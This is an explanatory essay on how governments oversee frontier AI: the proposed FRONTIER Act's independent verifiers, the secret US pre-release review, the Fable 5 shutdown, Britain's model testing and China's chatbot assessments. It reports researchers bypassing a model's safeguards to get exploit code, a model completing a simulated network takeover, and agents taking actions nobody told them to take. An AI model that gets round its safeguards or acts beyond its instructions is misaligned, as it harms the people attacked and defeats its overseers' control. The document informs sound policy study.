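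The bill's other penalties for careless work would be very weak. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless someone was killed or seriously injured and the plaintiff showed by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct was the cause. An IVO that carelessly overlooked a flaw could lose its licence but wouldn't owe the victims anything. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they acted in good faith and followed best practice.

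### After a bad report

The developer couldn't edit an IVO's report before the government saw it. The process would run as follows:

1. The IVO sends its report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO how it will respond to the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that response is enough.
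4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer sends the under secretary a summary with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

If new information made an earlier conclusion wrong, the IVO would have to send another report within seven days. METR's study of Anthropic had weaker terms, since Anthropic decided what to remove from the report. Under the bill, federal officials could read unredacted reports, and the under secretary would review disputed redactions.

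A developer that denied access, missed a deadline or broke its own framework could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. But it wouldn't automatically violate the law by having inadequate safeguards or rejecting the IVO's advice. The under secretary must make rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but that requirement is part of the rules on overseeing IVOs, so it may refer only to an IVO's own failings.

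The government's strongest power, to suspend work on a model or its use, would apply only when a catastrophic risk was present or impending. An IVO that found such a risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

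This leaves a large gap. Suppose an IVO reports that a model could help terrorists within a year unless its developer improves the safeguards, and the developer refuses. The report may embarrass the company, but the Secretary may have to wait until the danger is much closer before stopping anything. Fathom, the non-profit behind California's SB 813, welcomed the bill but wants the government to have powers it can use before a catastrophe is imminent. The power to order specific repairs would fill much of the gap, and a repair order would be easier to justify than a shutdown.

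The IVO checks would also start slowly. A very large developer would have to hire an IVO within a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If no applicant qualified, this duty would never begin. By contrast, developers would have to hire auditors for the yearly compliance audits within a year of the law's passage.

### The June draft and state laws

Many complaints about the FRONTIER Act are really about an earlier text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. It included IVO audits and whistleblower protection, among other measures. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that its sponsors split it up because it could have gone to as many as eight committees. Research, workforce and other measures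 went into separate bills, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. According to Trahan's office, it would have covered a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would use the provision to challenge state laws in court (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws.

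The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override fewer laws but has no end date. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks
- reporting of safety incidents

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets, so the sponsors evidently didn't intend the word "new" to protect laws already passed. Illinois would probably lose its yearly audit, and California couldn't adopt its November plan for compulsory testing by IVOs. California's register of auditors might survive because it puts duties on auditors instead of developers. New York City could keep its audits of hiring tools, since states and cities could still regulate the organisations that use AI.

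The two versions are easy to confuse. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected at a panel on 1 December to a three-year override that he attributed to the FRONTIER Act. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. The three-year limit is in the June draft, and someone with this concern should object even more to a permanent override.

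### Supporters and critics

In September OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's requirement for outside audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* notes that the company had never before supported such a federal mandate, but supports only parts of the bill. Sam Liccardo, a Californian Democrat, said at the event Saxena covered that both large developers and safety advocates were coming to support outside audits.

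They disagree more about state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one set of rules and warns that conflicting state laws would hurt small businesses most. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's own assumptions about faster AI adoption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about a bill that would override only rules on frontier safety. The argument about small businesses is weaker here too, because the bill covers so few developers.

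Critics on the other side want to keep the states' protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, considers the bill better than the June draft, but its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The second objection is particularly strong because an IVO can't ask for a document it doesn't know exists, and an employee could tell it where to look. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections.

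Schruers also argued at the December panel that legislators should first decide what an audit would measure and against which standards. The FRONTIER Act does part of this by setting a test of benefits against risks, but it leaves the methods to applicants and the under secretary. Fiefia said that Utah was considering compulsory audits of its own and was worried about companies choosing and paying their auditors.

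### The rewrite

Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Instead, on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would make the federal rules a minimum, so states could keep stricter laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

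A federal floor would answer the states' main objection, but someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. The Illinois law protects safety staff who report violations, which the FRONTIER Act as introduced doesn't do, but the federal bill has larger fines and more thorough checks. A court that compared the laws as a whole might reach a different answer from one that compared them clause by clause. The full text of the bill may settle this, but Trahan hadn't released it by the end of November.

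Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is likely to chair the main committee responsible for the bill, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). They will hold at least 259 House seats, enough to pass a bill but well short of the 290 votes needed to override a veto if every member votes. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected Congress to enact a comprehensive AI law within a year.

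## Government bodies that test models themselves

The FRONTIER Act would have the federal government license private organisations to check AI developers. Several governments already use their own staff for this. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers and can't stop a release. In China, a company must complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the public. American testing is officially voluntary, but in June 2026 the government showed that it could force a model off the market by other means. The EU's AI Office has strong powers to examine models but has barely begun to use them.

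### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit of NIST, an institute within the Commerce Department. It has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also signed agreements. Under these agreements, CAISI evaluates models before release. It can evaluate models with published weights without an agreement, as it did in April with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to NIST.

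Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that CAISI's duties aren't written into law, so an administration can change them without asking Congress. In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had already made CAISI take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. The government has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

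### The order of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), that gave security agencies the leading role. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities and consulting other officials.

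A model that could help someone make a nerve agent but was poor at hacking wouldn't meet this definition, and neither would the hiring tool, however biased it was. A developer has to ask whether its model is covered, because it can't work that out for itself as it could with a compute threshold.

The order invites developers of covered models to give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with "trusted partners", such as organisations that run critical infrastructure. This is often wrongly described as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to selected banks and power companies on 1 March and to everyone else on 1 April, the government could start testing on 30 January. It would also help choose the banks and power companies.

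The order sets no penalty for refusing and says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without statutory authority. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), a Senate bill from Mark Warner would provide that authority by making NSA review compulsory, with penalties. Participation is voluntary for now, but Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* warns that a developer that stays out risks damaging its reputation and drawing closer attention from national security officials.

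### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations working on cyberdefence. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

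On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from both models. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

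Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. If that is right, a few hours of comparative testing before the order might have shown that the finding was less alarming than it looked. The government has published no evidence, so outsiders have heard mostly Anthropic's side, which more than 100 cybersecurity leaders supported in an open letter. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

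Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models became available again the next day, although Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American organisations. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It has also promised government testers earlier access, help from its own engineers and a share of its computing power.

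One part of the Commerce Department was therefore testing Anthropic's models by agreement while another part could shut them down. The June shutdown can't have been a punishment for refusing the new voluntary review, because officials hadn't finished designing that review. But any developer that now thinks about refusing it knows the department can shut down its models.

Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it launched the model more widely only after the administration agreed in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is now voluntary in name only. The Center frequently criticizes the president, but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls the review "de facto licensing"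 in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Still, OpenAI might have agreed to wait even if nothing had happened to Anthropic.

This is worse than an open licensing law, which would normally set out what a developer has to show, how long officials have to decide, and how to appeal. The Atlantic Council adds that export controls normally target a particular use, such as building a weapon, and are a poor tool for switching off a whole service. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to provide a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and court review.

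### A secret framework

The administration says it finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. It briefed a few companies and told them it wouldn't publish the document. The public and much of the industry still don't know which models are covered, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Semafor found that companies outside the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know so little about.

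Protect Democracy, a non-profit, asked for the records in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. It also complains, in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), that nobody has disclosed the legal basis for the reviews. The government released 132 pages in mid-September, though Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stresses how partial the disclosure was. On 30 October officials withheld another 30 records in full, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials refused despite a September agreement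 with Protect Democracy.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish a review or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". A customer can't tell from this whether Astra passed easily, passed after fixes, or raised concerns that officials decided to accept.

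The White House says that some of the tests involve classified information and that it doesn't have to broadcast the unclassified parts either, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The first point is a good one, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train for it and could tell attackers which weaknesses worry the NSA most. But it doesn't justify hiding the rest. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules for encryption long used public thresholds, such as key length, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. The government could do the same here by publishing the abilities that trigger a review, the deadlines and a list of the models reviewed.

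CAISI still publishes advice on testing, although the public can't read what it finds when it tests a new model. In October it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in publishing ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take. The practices include using independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. CAISI is also asking for comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do things they couldn't otherwise do, according to NIST.

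### Britain: publication without a veto

The AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has no legal right to access models and no power to delay their release. Developers give it access because they want its expertise, because their rivals have given it access, or because they hope to avoid stricter rules. It exerts influence mainly by telling developers what it finds and, often, publishing its findings.

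In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier version of the model behind the June dispute. The first part used "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level exercises.

A short exercise doesn't show whether a model can keep an attack going, so the Institute also used a simulated company network. A full attack took 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over. The model was the first to finish the simulation, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

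Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had a 30% chance of succeeding, ten attempts would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success.

The network was also easier to attack than a well-run company's would be, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore couldn't conclude that Mythos Preview would defeat a well-defended target. Outsiders can weigh this limit because the Institute published it with the scores, whereas the American reviews are secret. But the evaluation covered only one kind of danger in one model, and it was up to the developer to decide how to respond.

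### China: a test before launch

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images or other content. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must complete a security assessment and file it with the authorities before launch. Most public chatbots meet this description, whatever their training compute. A company that uses a model only internally is exempt, so the file-editing agent and a hiring tool that only recruiters see probably wouldn't need a filing.

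A national standard that took effect in November 2025 describes what the assessment should include. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and answers too inaccurate or unreliable for the service's purpose. The company builds banks of test questions that cover these risks and draws random samples from them:

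| What the test checks | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The third test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything that sounds political. If 300 questions of each kind are sampled, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of the forbidden ones and no more than 15 of the permitted ones.

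The company can run the assessment itself or hire someone else. It then submits the results to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, whose staff can put their own questions to the model. These official questions are important because a company that writes its own test questions has a reason to make them easy. The national office makes the final decision.

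China's numerical criteria are much clearer than most of the criteria in American and European rules, and a second tester can repeat the test. They also make it possible to process many services. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had listed 346 that had completed the filing. But a pass rate of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, which might be tolerable for mild bias but would be far too lenient for instructions on making a weapon. The list of risks also mostly covers what a chatbot says, so testing against it reveals little about whether an agent could break into a network, which the British and American tests look for.

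A more basic objection is that many of the questions measure political obedience. A chatbot would lose marks for accurately describing a forbidden subject. If a government has the legal power to block dangerous models, it can also use that power to block models that embarrass it.

### What a government auditor does better

A government can test for dangers that it doesn't want to describe to anyone else. An evaluator has to know the correct recipe for an advanced biological weapon to tell whether a model has given it. Government specialists may have that knowledge, and they can check the model's answers against classified material that private evaluators don't have access to.

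Governments can also pass laws that let their officials insist on seeing a company's internal models. METR and Apollo have to negotiate what they may examine, and each of the six companies in the White House accord can choose its auditor and set the auditor's terms. CAISI and the British institute have no legal power to demand access, so they have to negotiate it too.

A government tester also doesn't lose income when a developer dislikes a report, so the problem of Gujarat's old system doesn't arise in the same form. But a civil servant's boss may care about the result as much as a client would. The government may also be a customer. CAISI has an agreement to help evaluate AI that federal agencies are considering buying, which is a second-party check in ISO/IEC terms.

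### What can go wrong

CAISI's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*, an Albanian account of an Associated Press investigation. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their third level of assurance would cost several million dollars a year for each company. At that price, CAISI's whole budget would cover perhaps two or three developers. OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre. Money alone wouldn't be enough, since there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, as Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press.

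The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign days after he took over. Some officials connected this with the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, left after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

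White House officials asked staff at the US centre for AI safety to report informally to one of their offices, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. They may be right, but that influence would depend on staying in the White House's favour, which would give the centre a reason to avoid reporting bad news.

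The pressure could also be directed at a particular company. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. This doesn't prove that the June shutdown was retaliation, and Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act. But because the criteria are secret, nobody outside the government can check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one party early access to a new model but not the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, though it would be hard to detect under the present rules.

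Governments often also want their AI industries to grow. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's "primary point of contact" in government, responsible for "harnessing and securing" commercial systems. Britain's department for technology is responsible for both the Institute and the sector's growth. Officials who have been persuading a developer to invest in the country may not welcome a report that the developer's best model is unsafe.

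I would rank secrecy first among these problems because it makes the others harder to correct. A small budget is public, and Congress can raise it, but if officials quietly change a classified finding, there may be nobody outside who knows enough to object.

### Which tests a government should write

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, suggest a way to decide who should develop each test. They first ask who could develop it, which depends on the expertise, access to the model and money required, and on whether the test involves classified information. Among those who could, they then ask who would be quickest and who is independent enough, given how bad the harm could be. A conflict of interest matters less if someone else can verify that the test works.

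They apply this to three examples:

| Test | Why | Who should develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Can experts with deep access get detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon from the model? | Classified knowledge, extensive access, very serious harm | A government body |
| Does the model help people who have only public information make progress towards a biological weapon? | Specialist knowledge, but little that is classified | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies too |
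| Can a tester with black-box access get help with a cyberattack? | Plenty of expertise outside government, little need for secrets | Outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies too |

The third example raises a problem for the American order, which puts all its testing of cyber capabilities into a classified process. Some of that work, such as tests built on flaws that only the NSA knows about, surely needs secrecy. But on these criteria, outside groups that publish their methods could do a good part of it. The British evaluation of Mythos Preview shows that a government can reveal a good deal about such a test without giving away an attack.

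The criteria are for choosing who should write a test, and someone else may run it. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the two jobs are hard to separate, since an evaluator may need to know how a test was built to interpret the score. They also don't say how to weigh the criteria when they conflict. If a test is urgent, for example, the group that can write it fastest may be the AI company with the most to gain from a good result. Some of the paper's contributors worked for evaluators, including Apollo Research and the British institute, which both stand to benefit if governments pay for more of this work.

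The evidence also fits their advice that governments should support many evaluators so that no public body becomes a single point of failure. When the White House stopped CAISI from publishing, the public lost its main official source on the abilities of new American models, but METR and the British institute could still publish.

### The call from nearly 30 countries

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate and no institute able to test frontier models. In 2026 nearly 30 countries supported a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Finland's foreign ministry, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in October. The statement doesn't oblige any company to admit outside evaluators, so its supporters hope to use their combined markets as leverage. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could work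 with California to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the statement's guidelines.

This could work if the countries agree on what they want. A developer could ignore a request from Finland alone, but would find it harder to ignore the same request from 30 governments and the state where it has its headquarters. But Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expects an international framework to be very hard to create until the United States has one of its own.

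Smaller countries could also rely on another government's tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that institutes in countries with frontier developers could run the most critical evaluations for the rest. This would help only if the other governments could see the results, and the American framework may make that harder. One unknown that Conner (2026) lists in *The Many Open Questions* is whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, even the British institute could lose early access to the American models it was set up to test.
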